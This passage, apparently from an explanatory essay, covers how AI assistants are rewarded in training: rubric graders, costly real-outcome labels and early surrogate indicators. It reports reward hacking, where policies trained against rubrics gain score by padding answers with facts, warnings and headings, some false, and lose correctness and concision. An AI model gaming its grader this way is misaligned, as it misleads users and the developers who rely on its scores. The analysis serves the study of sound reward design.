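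With the weak grader, many of the gains were false. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last check. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

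The policy trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the end. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reliably reproduced reward hacking by planting known biases in a grader.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. With the rubric, the panel of three models chose the responses of the policy trained with the strong grader over the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel chose the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

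Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding something. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but they cannot list every way it could go wrong. A policy can therefore score higher by adding facts, warnings and headings, even if some are false. The split was less extreme among the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, at 76% to 23%.

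This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights. All the judges were also language models, so although they reached opposite verdicts with and without a rubric, we don't know which verdict people would share. Still, anyone who reported only the rubric score would have called this training a success. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes having the grader increase the weight of each "avoid" criterion until breaking it loses at least as many points as padding could gain, but a model would again have to decide how much each criterion counts.

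### What it costs to wait for the real result

Using real outcomes would avoid some of these problems but leave developers with far fewer labels. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) tested a nutrition chatbot in a seven-week randomised trial. Participants logged their meals daily and filled in a weekly questionnaire, and the researchers used reminders and gift vouchers to keep them doing so. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors could rank several responses in one sitting. Kaul and Khurshid looked for reusable tests of treatment decisions among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 that used real outcomes.

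Late labels are also hard to interpret because a conversation is only one of many influences on what happens to a person. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) measured distress after a single session with a chatbot. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the group that used the chatbot and by 7.26 points in the control group. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, so a reward equal to each user's improvement would mostly reflect the passage of time.

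Comparing average improvement between groups removes this error, but individual results still vary widely. The standard deviation was about 10 points, while the chatbot's apparent effect was 2.6. To detect a difference of that size between two chatbots, at two standard errors, a developer would need about 115 people in each group. The developer would get one comparison between whole chatbots, without learning which messages had helped. The result would also come a month late, when the developer may well have replaced both chatbots.

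### Early indicators

Companies often use a result they can measure soon to predict one that comes later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of the service. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect at day 63. The statistical conclusions from these predictions matched those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

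But among the versions that the full data showed to be worth launching, the early prediction identified only 65% to 79%. Both figures can be true because most changes make no clear difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes really help. An indicator that identifies only 70 of them and wrongly approves 20 others is still right about 95% of the 1,000 changes.

This indicator is fairly successful, but Netflix had the advantages of predicting a later value of the same measure, using randomised experiments and having a great deal of past data. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, warns that an early value of a measure can be a poor predictor of its later value for new products and for rare, one-off events. One of its examples is travel bookings, so a trip planner would need other signs that a user intends to travel, and even a booking wouldn't show that the trip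 went well.

In Liang and colleagues' shop, satisfaction at the end of the chat was useless as an early indicator, because it was the same for a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them. Early indicators can mislead in medicine too. Kaul and Khurshid point out that trials found several kinds of cancer screening less worthwhile than doctors had expected, because finding more disease early doesn't always help patients.

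Developers can also use a small number of real outcomes to improve a rubric, instead of training on the outcomes directly. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model scores unfinished attempts against a rubric, and the method chooses the weights for the rubric's criteria that best predict which attempts will end with the better result. The weights don't depend on someone's opinion of what matters, and the rubric can score new attempts before they finish. For advice, a developer could follow up a sample of users and fit the weights in the same way. This would take far more cases than in coding, because chance and other influences have such a large effect on what happens to each user.
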